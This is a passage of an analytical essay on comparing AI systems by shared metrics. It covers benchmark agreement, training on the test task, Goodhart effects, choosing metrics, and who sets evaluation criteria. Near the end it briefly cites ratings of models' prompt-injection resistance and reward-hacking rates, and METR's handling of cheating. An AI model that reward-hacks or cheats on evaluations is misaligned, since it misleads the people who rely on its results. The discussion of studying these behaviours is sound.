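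Freiesleben and Zezulka describe further evidence from different datasets, not just copies of one test. Simon Kornblith's group found that 16 ImageNet models ranked in almost the same order on other image-classification tasks. Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot, a dataset meant to differ from ImageNet in almost everything but size, and trained six important model designs on it from scratch. The improvements from one design to the next were similar to those on ImageNet.

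Two researchers who disagreed about which of these designs classified photographs better could therefore have used any of several tests and reached the same answer. They would not even have had to agree on the test, which is more than the settlement claim needs. But all the tests measured accuracy at classifying images, so a phone maker who cared about battery life would have learned nothing about it from them.

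### One factor behind many tests

Benchmarks for language models cover much more varied abilities, from chemistry to story-writing. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme views of how the scores are related. In the first, which is implicit in many leaderboards, every benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability. In the second, one general ability accounts for everything the scores have in common, and the rest is noise.

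We can write the second view as

s = λg + e

where s is a model's score on one benchmark, g is its general ability, and e is whatever is peculiar to that benchmark. The loading λ says how strongly the benchmark reflects general ability. If we put all scores on a common scale with a variance of 1, λ² is the share of the variation that general ability explains.

If e were always zero and every loading were positive, each benchmark would rank the models by g. Every average with positive weights would give the same ranking, because it would equal g multiplied by a positive number. A firm that cares mostly about coding and a laboratory that cares mostly about science would therefore choose the same model without having to agree on weights.

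In several analyses, a single factor explains most of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 language models on ten common benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation, with every loading above 0.76. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put the figure at 90%, compared with the 40–60% usually attributed to general intelligence in people, but it covered only 19 models and five benchmarks. The pattern seems to extend even to creativity. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variation.

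The pattern is weaker in *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), which covers 12 benchmarks of how well models understand the physical world. The main component explained 55.2% of the variance, and general capability accounted for roughly half of the agreement between benchmarks.

A figure of 75% sounds as if it should settle most comparisons, but how much it settles depends on how far apart the two models are. Suppose general ability explains 75% of the variation on each of two tests, and the rest is random and unrelated between them. If all the quantities follow a bell curve, the chances are:

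| Gap in general ability (standard deviations) | One test puts the abler model first | Two tests agree on the order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 89% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 61% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 53% |

The choice of test hardly matters when the gap between two models is large, but when the gap is small, two tests agree only slightly more often than chance. Studies of this kind tend to include both weak and strong models, which raises the correlations between tests. In the example, the correlation between the two tests is 0.75 across all models, but it would fall to 0.25 in a group whose general ability was only a third as spread out. People mostly argue about closely matched models, such as Astra and Fable 5.1, where the common factor does the least to make tests agree.

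A general factor in capability scores also does not measure price or speed, and some of the safety scores that Ren and colleagues studied fell as capability rose.

### Preparing for the exam

Two models can also get different scores because one was trained more for the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating, which is training a model on the test questions themselves. Training on the test task means using knowledge of what the test is like, for example by including many multiple-choice questions in the training data. They regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

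Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, which developers had not yet trained to follow instructions. For the same amount of computing power in training, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and by about 19 on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The newer models' advantage disappeared after the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K.

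Two further experiments make the explanation more convincing. In the first, the researchers gave the extra training to only some of the older models, which gave those models a lead much like that of the newer ones. The lead disappeared when all the older models received the training. In the second, the researchers changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no significant advantage when the scoring was based on which answer a model rated most probable as a continuation of the text, but they had a large one when the same questions came with a list of options to choose from. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have become better at multiple-choice tests in general.

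Preparing the models equally changed their ranking as well as their scores. Models moved an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, where one moved 21, and 4.8 places on MMLU.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage there. The organisers did not ban such training, and athletes everywhere took it up. Similarly, the researchers propose that evaluators give every model the same practice before the test.

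*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared how 24 benchmarks ranked 61 models, before and after giving every model the same training for each benchmark. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the models as released, the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs, ignoring ties. After training, it was 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and a single component explained 86% of the variation in scores after training.

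Both sides can use this result. It supports the settlement claim by suggesting that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from unequal preparation, and that models would rank fairly consistently if they were equally prepared. But somebody still has to decide whether preparation should count, which supports the relocation claim. A firm that will use a model as it comes has reason to prefer the first ranking, because a well-prepared model may work better from the first day, while a firm that plans to train the model further on its own documents has reason to prefer the second. Zhang and colleagues make much the same distinction between performance on release and potential.

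The method also has practical limits. All 61 models had at most 14 billion parameters, small enough for the researchers to train themselves, and many tasks have no suitable practice data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses a form of practice that needs no extra training data, and it also brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, much closer together. But an outsider usually can't retrain a company's private model, or even find out how it was trained. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most language models have no public figures on how much their training data overlap with the tests. Rivals can rerun one another's tests, but they can't check one of the conditions that make the scores comparable.

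### When the metric becomes the target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people rely on them for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This happens because a score usually reflects both the quality people want and other things that raise the score.

Suppose the makers of Alder and Birch, the two invoice readers, each have ten weeks before a public test. A week spent improving how a system reads invoices adds one point each to its usefulness and its score. A week spent adapting it to the test's format adds three points to its score and none to its usefulness. These gains stop after four weeks of such work.

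| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks spent on reading invoices | 10 | 6 |
| Weeks spent on the test's format | 0 | 4 |
| Gain in usefulness | 10 | 6 |
| Gain in score, as released | 10 | 18 |
| Gain in score, after the evaluator gives both full practice in the format | 22 | 18 |

As released, the less useful system has the higher score. If both makers had spent four weeks on the format, the scores would have been inflated but in the right order. A metric that developers prepare for can still be useful for ranking systems, as long as everyone prepares to the same extent. ImageNet may have lasted so well partly because its competitors mostly trained on the same images, whereas developers of language models choose their own training data.

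The last row also shows how the proposed remedy changes the makers' incentives. If the evaluator will provide all the practice in the format, Birch's maker gains nothing by spending four weeks on it. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves a more general result using game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. Under current benchmarks, the competition between developers has no such equilibrium. If evaluators train all the models before testing them, under mild conditions there is exactly one, and at that equilibrium the benchmark ranks the models by their underlying quality.

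Training a model to do well on a benchmark can also be useful. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects a model's training data by scoring documents on their similarity to the questions in chosen benchmarks. If those questions resemble what users ask, the users benefit too.

MMLU shows how the link between a metric and its purpose can weaken. It is meant to test knowledge, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models' advantage on it also disappeared when the questions were no longer multiple choice, so the newer models did not necessarily know more. Two developers who shared MMLU as their metric would have counted skill at picking between four options as progress, although that skill is of little use to a student who asks a chatbot open questions about history.

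### Choosing tasks and choosing results

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) re-ranked about 55 models on SuperGLUE as if the benchmark had included only four of its eight tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings.

Roughly 50 of the models never came first under any choice of four tasks, so the number of different orders matters less to someone who only needs one good model. The test was good at eliminating models but poor at ordering the best ones, as one would expect if a common factor separates models that are far apart. But papers often claim first place, and on this evidence that claim may depend on which four tasks the designers picked.

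Dehghani and colleagues also say that unified benchmarks have led to incredible progress. They worry most about fields that lack them, such as recommender systems, where researchers can choose tests that suit the model they have already built.

Companies that release language models have similar freedom. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A few were widely used, including AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Different developers also described the same benchmark as evidence of different abilities. Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks work less as standard measuring tools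 than as "flexible narrative devices" for positioning a product in the market.

These findings do not refute the claim that a shared metric settles which system is better, because that claim applies only once people share a metric. They show that a shared metric is often missing where most people read about new models. Two equally good models could each lead on half of 20 benchmarks by chance, and each company could then truthfully report ten wins. Someone who wants a shared metric can use an index such as Epoch AI's or Artificial Analysis's. She then relies on its makers' choice of tasks, but they did not choose those tasks to favor one of the models.

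### What else changed in 2012

When AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, its error rate was 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. It was the only entry that used deep learning, in which networks with many layers learn from large amounts of data. By 2014 nearly every entry used it. People often cite this as an example of a shared metric settling an argument, because researchers who had largely dismissed such networks changed their minds when they saw the result.

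Dotan and Milli (2020) argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that the result also changed what researchers counted as success. Deep-learning models from one Swiss laboratory had already won four computer vision competitions between May 2011 and September 2012, which raises the question of why this victory had so much more effect.

They think the size of the dataset is part of the answer. In 2010 the older and better-established PASCAL VOC contest had 19,737 images in 20 classes, while ImageNet had 1,461,406 in 1,000. Some critics had seen little point in so many classes when systems could not yet recognise one kind of object well. After 2012, many researchers came to believe that progress would come from more data and computing power. The computing power used for leading results, which had been doubling about every two years, began to double every three and a half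 months.

Deep learning does best when data and computing power are plentiful. Other methods, such as support vector machines, often do better with small datasets. If one method is ahead with a thousand examples and another with a million, the winner of a contest depends on how many examples the organisers provide. Dotan and Milli conclude that judging methods where data and computing power are plentiful biases the comparison towards deep learning.

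They add that these conditions carry social and political values. Expensive hardware gives an advantage to large companies and makes others dependent on them. Training uses a lot of energy, and collecting data about people can threaten their privacy. A metric that records only accuracy gives these effects no weight.

Those who think shared metrics settle which system is better can reply that deep learning went on to succeed almost everywhere else. If ImageNet had merely favoured deep learning, we would expect deep learning to have done poorly on other measures. Instead, it took over speech recognition and translation, and the protein models recognised by a Nobel Prize also used it. In 2020 Dotan and Milli named logical reasoning as an area where it did less well, but six years later Astra was solving open problems in mathematics. Dotan and Milli also quoted Kornblith's group as saying that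 nobody had systematically tested whether better ImageNet models do better on other vision tasks. Kornblith's group ran such a test in the same paper, and the order of the models held.

I think this reply refutes the idea that deep learning rose because of a quirk in one benchmark. Researchers in 2012 bet that success on ImageNet would carry over to other problems, and it did.

It is less effective against the rest of the argument. Most of the later successes also took place where data and computing power were plentiful, so they do not show which method is best where these are scarce. They also do not show how far other methods would have come with the same investment. Kornblith's 16 models were all deep networks, so their stable order is not evidence of how deep learning compares with the alternatives.

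A clinic with only 200 scans can now take a network that somebody else trained on millions of images and adapt it to its own patients. Deep learning may then be the clinic's best choice even when the metric is accuracy on small datasets. But the clinic depends on whoever could afford to train the original network, which is the concentration of power that worried Dotan and Milli.

Later accuracy also could not refute the drawbacks they list. In 2012, a public funder could have accepted every score in the ImageNet contest, and even foreseen deep learning's later success, and still funded research on methods that a small laboratory could run on its own computers.

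## Justifying the choice of metric

One public funder may want research that small laboratories can afford, while another wants the lowest error rate, whoever achieves it. Each has a reason to judge methods by a different metric. If some of these reasons are better than others, the funders can argue about the metric as they would about anything else. If none are, the choice is arbitrary, and a shared metric shows little more than whose preference prevailed. Philosophers of science have long debated the related question of whether scientists can and should keep their social and political values out of their reasoning.

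### The value-free ideal

According to the value-free ideal, social, ethical and political values should play no part in deciding which conclusions the evidence supports. They may still influence what scientists study and what people do with the results. The ideal also allows epistemic values, qualities that are supposed to indicate truth, such as the accuracy and consistency on Kuhn's list. In *For Values in Science*, Brown describes a near consensus among specialists that the ideal is untenable, although new defences appear regularly.

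Lusk and Elliott trace the dispute to different views of what scientists are assessing. If the only aim is to find out whether a claim is true, only signs of truth are relevant, so anyone who wants other values to count must think that assessment has some further aim. Comparisons between AI systems often have one. The bookkeeper's wish to keep her suppliers happy is no evidence about whether Alder's mean error is 90 euros, but it is relevant to whether Alder is the better system for her.

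### Could a perfect engineer avoid value judgements?

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson (2024) argues that even a superhuman engineer with no selfish motives or commercial pressures could not design a machine-learning program without relying on social or ethical values, at least if the program uses real data and affects people.

Her argument starts from the fact that any finite set of data is consistent with many general conclusions. If a system has read a thousand invoices correctly, it may read all invoices well, or it may fail whenever a supplier changes its layout. To predict how the system will do next year, an engineer has to make an assumption that goes beyond the data, such as that next year's invoices will look like this year's. Defenders of the value-free ideal accept this, as long as the engineer chooses her assumptions for epistemic reasons.

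Johnson replies that the engineer would still have to justify preferring epistemic values to others. She borrows an example from the philosopher Helen Longino, who contrasts novelty, from a list drawn from feminist work on science, with Kuhn's value of consistency with accepted theories. Someone who thinks accepted theories have helped to oppress women has a political reason to prefer novelty. Longino argues that preferring consistency in that situation is political too, because it means accepting things as they are.

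Johnson adds that an epistemic value such as simplicity can bring social values with it. Her example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which the US drug regulator approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. About twenty years later, it emerged that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should have, and that many women were still unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson thinks the original researchers kept things simple by treating the male body as the standard case, and that this simplicity reflected a society that put men first.

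The Ambien case supports a weaker conclusion than the one Johnson draws. The assumption that one dose suits everyone was false, and a researcher who cared only about predicting the drug's effects would have had reason to test it. Social values may well explain why nobody did, but more attention to accuracy would have exposed the mistake.

Johnson's remarks about loss functions are more relevant to metrics. She says that an engineer ideally wants the loss function, the ℓ in the formula for a benchmark score, to match the actual loss from a wrong prediction, but that this loss can be measured on many dimensions. The engineer cannot decide whether to count the bookkeeper's hours or the supplier's missing 900 euros by focusing more on accuracy, because she needs a loss function before she can measure accuracy.

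### When value-ladenness is trivial

Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, distinguishes four things people may mean when they call a choice value-laden:

- Values justify the choice.
- Values motivate the person who makes it.
- Somebody's values helped to cause it.
- The choice affects something that people value.

Suppose a trade magazine tests AI systems that read invoices and scores them by mean error because its editor finds that easiest to explain. The magazine's wish to help small firms was one cause of this choice, and the choice affects which firms lose money. Neither fact shows that the editor needed a value judgement to justify using mean error.

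Ward calls the claim that science involves values fairly trivial in one sense, since people pursue science partly for practical ends and spend more on human diseases than on koala diseases. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, uses an earlier version of Ward's point. Nearly every machine-learning project starts with a problem that somebody thought worth solving and has consequences for people, so values are bound to be among its causes and effects. Sterkenburg therefore concentrates on engineers' reasons for their choices.

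Ward also discusses the objection that values aren't the only way to fill the gap when evidence runs out, because a scientist could toss a coin. If the editor tosses a coin between accuracy and mean error, she reaches a winner without a value judgement. But a supplier who loses 900 euros can still ask why she left the choice to chance, and she can't honestly say that it made no difference. The toss doesn't give her a justification to offer the supplier, which fits Ward's view that the argument from inductive risk makes most sense as a claim about what scientists need to justify their choices.

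### What epistemic reasons can do

Sterkenburg thinks that arguments like Johnson's move too quickly from the claim that the data are not enough to the claim that social values must fill the gap, because knowledge of the subject can also fill it. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues built a neural network to read handwritten digits from mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. They designed it on the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is likely to be worth detecting in other parts. The training images alone did not establish this, but earlier work on recognising shapes gave the team good reason to believe it, and would have done so whatever their politics.

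LeCun's team also made choices that accuracy did not determine. A post office cares about the share of digits the network gets wrong. Training usually adjusts a neural network in many small steps, which requires a measure that changes smoothly. The share of errors doesn't, so the team used mean squared error for training instead.

These two measures can rank the same networks differently. Suppose two networks score ten pictures of a seven from 0 to 1, where any score above 0.5 counts as reading the picture as a seven. The first network gives 0.55 every time, so it makes no mistakes and has a mean squared error of 0.2025. The second gives 0.95 nine times and 0.05 once, so it makes one mistake but has a lower mean squared error of 0.0925.

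Sterkenburg leaves open whether to group such practical reasons with ethical and social values. Either way, they matter less for comparing finished systems. An evaluator who isn't training the networks doesn't need a smooth measure and can count the misread digits.

Sterkenburg's defence of epistemic reasons covers less of the dispute about metrics than it might seem to. For most of his argument, he treats the loss function and any fairness criterion as part of the problem the engineer has to solve, and looks for epistemic reasons in how she solves it, when the metric has already been chosen. He says that this division is hard to maintain in real projects, where other values inevitably enter. He argues persuasively that epistemic considerations are more than social values in disguise, since whether an assumption about images helps a network read digits is not a political question. But this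 does not give the bookkeeper and her supplier an epistemic reason to prefer the same metric.

### The regress

Suppose the bookkeeper says she chose accuracy because it best predicts how much time she will spend on corrections. The supplier asks why her time should be the standard. She says her firm can't afford another clerk, and he asks why that should matter to him. Each standard she gives seems to need another to support it.

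Johnson thinks that attempts to justify a purely epistemic list of values lead to a regress like this one. In a footnote, she suggests that since people have to stop justifying at some point, the decision to stop must be practical and depend on other values. Sterkenburg answers that this assumes somebody has to make such a decision. He also points out that if epistemic reasons have no ultimate foundation, it doesn't follow that moral or political values can provide one. For example, the supplier can question the bookkeeper's view of fairness just as easily as her statistics.

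*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* takes the regress a step further by seeking a standard for judging rules about which values are legitimate. It proposes that any such rule must lead to systems that are adequate for their context, in Parker's sense. One of its examples is a tool that rates the sentiment of academic job applicants' CVs. The tool counts "I am a highly motivated individual" as positive and "I am interested in a software development role" as neutral. Labelling every sentence correctly would not justify using the tool to choose lecturers. But the paper also accepts that there can be reasons to reject a purpose outright, so adequacy for a purpose cannot always be the final justification.

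Most arguments about metrics stop long before this, because the people involved reach something none of them wants to question. They may share a purpose, find that the choice of metric makes no difference, or agree on a fair way to choose.

### Start from a stated purpose

Lusk and Elliott develop Rudner's belt buckle example. The same batch might be good enough to hold up trousers but not to hold a driver in a seat belt, so an inspector who asks only whether the buckles are defective may have to answer both yes and no. Lusk and Elliott recommend stating the purpose in the claim. "Adequate for trousers" can then be true while "adequate for seat belts" is false, and the inspector can tell from each claim what to test and how reliable the buckles have to be.

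They also discuss a fast method of assessing chemicals that California tried out. It made slightly more mistakes of both kinds than the standard method, but the standard method was so slow that many toxic chemicals stayed on the market while they waited for assessment. Suppose the two methods did this in one year:

| | Standard method | Fast method |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals assessed | 200 | 2,000 |
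| Toxic chemicals caught | 19 out of 20 | 180 out of 200 |
| Harmless chemicals wrongly flagged | 9 out of 180 | 180 out of 1,800 |

The standard method is 95% accurate and the fast one 90%, but the fast one catches more than nine times as many toxic chemicals. An agency that wants to protect the public quickly has reason to judge the methods by the number of toxic chemicals they catch. A manufacturer whose harmless product is among the 180 wrongly flagged may reply that this is not what effective regulation means, and Lusk and Elliott acknowledge that people interpret the phrase differently. Deriving a metric from a purpose justifies the metric to people who share that purpose and gives everyone else a specific purpose to object to.

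Lusk and Elliott hope this approach can partly reconcile defenders and critics of the value-free ideal. Scientists could assess a claim such as "this method is adequate for protecting the public" for its truth alone, even though values shaped the purpose. They expect critics to object that inductive risk returns, and suggest writing the required chance of success into the claim. This solves only part of the problem. If the bookkeeper specifies that a system must keep her corrections under four hours in 95% of months, she has said how reliable it must be, but she still has to decide how many months of evidence she needs before accepting that the system meets that standard.

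### Show that the choice makes no difference

Suppose the bookkeeper tests a third system, Cedar, on the same ten invoices. Cedar reads nine correctly and is off by 10 euros on the other.

| | Errors in euros, from smallest to largest |
|---|---|
| Alder | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 900 |
| Birch | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 |
| Cedar | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 |

In every column of this line-up, Cedar's error is no larger than Alder's or Birch's. Cedar therefore does at least as well as both under any metric that averages a penalty for each invoice, provided the penalty depends only on the size of the error and never falls as the error grows. Accuracy, mean error, mean squared error and accuracy with a tolerance of 10 euros all meet this condition. The bookkeeper and her supplier can both choose Cedar without agreeing on a metric, just as people can agree on a dominant system without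 agreeing on weights. If only Alder and Birch are for sale, the choice depends on the metric again.

This approach still requires a view about which metrics are reasonable. The condition above treats overpaying and underpaying alike. Alder's mistake would make the bookkeeper underpay by 900 euros, and Cedar's might make her overpay by 10. If she can always send the rest of a payment later but never recovers an overpayment, a metric that ranks Alder first is sensible. The regress returns in a milder form, because people need to agree only on which metrics to rule out, which is often easier than agreeing on which one to use.

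### Agree on a fair way to choose

People who cannot agree on a purpose may still accept a metric because of how they chose it. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) describes how bodies that write technical standards use procedure to reach agreement. The International Organization for Standardization has strict voting procedures, rules for balanced representation and policies for dealing with objections. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets standards for the internet, relies on "rough consensus". Someone who disagrees with the chosen standard can still have reason to follow it, because she had a chance to object and a shared standard is useful.

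A committee needs evidence about what each metric measures before it votes, because a vote can't make a metric measure what people want to know. If the committee adopts a test that contains only printed invoices, the scores won't show how well systems read handwriting.

It also helps to vote on the metric before anyone has seen the scores. Anderson argues in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* that values influence research illegitimately when they drive it to a predetermined conclusion. If the members already know that mean error favours Birch, voting for mean error is in effect voting for Birch.

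### Three rules for mixed claims

In 2018, Anna Alexandrova proposed rules for handling mixed claims, such as "long commutes reduce well-being". Researchers can time people's journeys but have to decide what counts as well-being. Alexandrova did not want scientists to give up such claims. In outline, her rules are:

1. Identify the value judgements that the claim takes for granted.
2. Check whether the claim survives disagreement about those judgements.
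3. If it doesn't, consult the people concerned.

Suppose a hospital wants a system to answer patients' emails, and a consultant says that Gemini 4 Argon is safer than GPT-6.2 Astra. This claim assumes a view about which dangers matter most. On Gray Swan's tracker, Argon was best at resisting prompt injection, while Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking. The claim therefore fails the second check, since someone who worries mainly about a system taking shortcuts has reason to call Astra safer.

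The hospital should then consult patients, doctors and the staff who would have to deal with any damage. If they agree that letting a stranger obtain medical records is far worse than cutting corners, the hospital can justify saying that Argon is safer for this job. If they disagree, the hospital can report the two results separately without calling either system safer.

This kind of consultation seems to give values a more direct role than Douglas allows. She thinks values may affect how much evidence scientists demand, but must not serve as evidence. *Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science* examines this tension and suggests that, if we combine Anderson's views with Alexandrova's, we should expect values to help support the ethical part of a mixed claim. This seems right for the hospital. The patients' view that leaked records are worse is a reason to call Argon safer,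 but not to revise the rate at which attacks on it succeeded.

### Who sets the criteria

Patients seldom have any say in how evaluators test AI systems. Abdu and Jacobs argue that the companies that build and sell the systems also play a key role in designing and promoting the tests, and that policymakers treat those tests as standards. People in other fields usually agree on a standard before they test products against it, but in AI the test comes first and often takes the standard's place. A company that designs a test for child safety or election misinformation can then seem like an authority on the subject, although it may know much less than people who have worked on it for years.

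Abdu and Jacobs doubt that making AI tests more like standards would be enough, because standard-setting has its own problems. Powerful companies have pushed for complicated standards that make it harder for competitors to enter a market, and since about the 1980s small groups of private firms have set standards without wider consultation. Abdu and Jacobs want agreed standards to come before tests, and they want the public interest represented when people develop either.

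Abdu and Jacobs's argument is about authority more than accuracy. It doesn't show that tests designed by companies rank systems wrongly, and a company may know better than anyone where its own model fails. They also discuss the US Senate testimony of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI testing was much less developed than the testing of cars and aeroplanes. They interpret this as a case for delaying regulation and funding more technical research. It may have served that purpose, but the Oxford-led review of 445 benchmarks gives some reason to think Amodei was right about the state of testing.

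The European Union's 2024 AI Act gives public authorities a larger role. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but doesn't define that level. European standards bodies write detailed standards at the European Commission's request, and the law presumes that a company following them meets the requirements they cover. National governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part in the drafting, but national standards bodies cast the votes. A job applicant can complain to a national authority about a system that breaks the rules, but has no direct say in which errors the standard counts.

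The Act lists benchmarks among the things the Commission may consider when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale danger. The Commission can update those benchmarks, and a company can argue that its model does not belong in the category.

Outside evaluators can make a result more trustworthy, but they don't always choose the criteria. METR chose its own criteria when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and readers who disagree with its rule for handling cheating can use the figures it published for two other rules. An auditor who checked whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework would be using thresholds that OpenAI wrote. The audit could show that the company had applied them properly, but not that it had set them at the right level.

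### Experts and the people affected

There is a good case for leaving metrics to experts when a bad choice is hard to spot. Few patients would notice that an AUC might weigh false positives against false negatives differently for different classifiers, and few users of a coding assistant would find the tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject correct programs. Experts can also keep test questions secret, and publicly debating test questions about weapons could spread dangerous information.

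But someone can know how to test a system without knowing how its mistakes affect people. The supplier knows what a missing 900 euros does to his business, and patients know what it is like to wait a week for a second scan. Abdu and Jacobs want the people affected and experts on the harm to join AI experts in deciding how to measure it.

Wider participation takes time, well-funded groups may dominate it, and the people who turn up may not be typical of those affected. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* also warns against expecting public deliberation to produce a single ranking of values that everyone in a diverse society supports.

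Experts and the people affected can divide the work. Lusk and Elliott describe a team that built a model to help the Dutch government compare ways of adapting the Rhine delta to climate change. The modellers and stakeholders decided together that the model had to be accurate enough to rank the promising policies and fast enough to run many simulations. The team therefore accepted inaccuracies that were too small to matter for the decision.

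A clinic could similarly ask patients how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed tumour. If every answer was above 13.5, the break-even point in the earlier comparison, the clinic's statisticians could recommend system A. If some patients said five and others said fifty, the clinic would have to decide how to settle the disagreement, and patients would have reason to want a say in that too.
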